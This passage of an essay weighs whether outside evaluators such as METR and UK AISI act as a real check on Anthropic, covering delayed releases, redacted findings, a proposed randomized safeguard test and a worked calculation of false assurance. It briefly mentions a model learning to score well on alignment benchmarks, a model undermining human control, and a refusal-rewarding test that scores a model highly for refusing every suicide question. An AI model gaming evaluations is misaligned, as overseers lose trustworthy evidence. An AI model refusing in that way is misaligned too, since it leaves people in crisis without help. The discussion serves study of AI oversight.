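Anthropic also held back a group of models. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei said the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting, but he was defending the company's record, so he had a reason to emphasize the loss.

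Both cases show that a company will sometimes give up time in the market for safety. Internal tests prompt this more visibly than outside ones, which isn't surprising given how late most outsiders see a model. Outsiders may still influence these decisions, because a company that expects METR or UK AISI to find a problem has more reason to postpone a launch itself. The public would then see only an internal decision.

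### Findings that nobody outside can see

The published cases are a biased sample, because the company usually influences what gets published. Suppose evaluators find 20 flaws and the public report describes eight, all of them fixed. Readers can't tell whether the company fixed any of the other 12, so its true repair rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

The same problem affects findings about a company's progress. After four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks on the work, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could help competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly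 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. The public learned more than it would have without METR, but it still can't check the central estimate.

There is also no good comparison with companies that had no outside evaluation. Even if those companies had more incidents, that would not prove that evaluation reduces incidents, because companies that invite evaluators may already be more careful.

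A fairer test could take place inside a single company with, say, 20 safeguards. Evaluators could examine ten at random and give the company a month to make repairs. A second team, not told which ten had been examined, would then attack all 20 with new methods. If the examined safeguards held up better, the evaluation would be the likely reason. The company might apply what it learned to the other ten before the attack, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. It would also need to examine those ten soon after the test.

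### Does evaluation create false assurance?

Some critics think outside evaluation can do more harm than good if it makes people trust a company too much. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

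Gyges is right that METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and readers see only the reviews that Anthropic's terms allow. But the October review is hard to explain if METR simply approves what Anthropic tells it. METR can provide useful criticism without a bank regulator's powers, as long as nobody presents it as a regulator.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. Cotra values outside evaluation but worries that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", even when the evaluator is fully independent. Companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on an alignment benchmark may simply have learned during training how to do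 well on it.

Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports a similar warning from Anthropic, which gives the example of a test that rewards refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score highly but fail to direct a person in crisis to human help.

The harm from false assurance depends on how good the evaluation is and how people react to a pass. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that evaluators catch half of the dangerous ones and never fail a safe one. Of the 950 models that pass, 50 are dangerous, or about 5%, so a pass roughly halves the risk but is far from proof of safety. If evaluators catch only 10 of the 100 dangerous models, 90 of the 990 that pass are dangerous, or about 9%, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

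Suppose companies relax their other precautions after a pass, doubling the expected harm from each dangerous model they release. With the better evaluation, the 50 models would then do as much expected harm as 100 would have without any evaluation, so the benefit disappears. With the weaker one, total expected harm would be 80% higher than without any evaluation.

This is a good argument against treating a pass as permission to drop other safeguards, but a weaker one against evaluating at all, since without evaluators the public would have only the company's word. The danger of false assurance is greatest when a company can quote the evaluator's conclusion and keep the reasons private. A reader who learned only that METR had agreed with Anthropic in October would not know that METR considered the evidence far from adequate.
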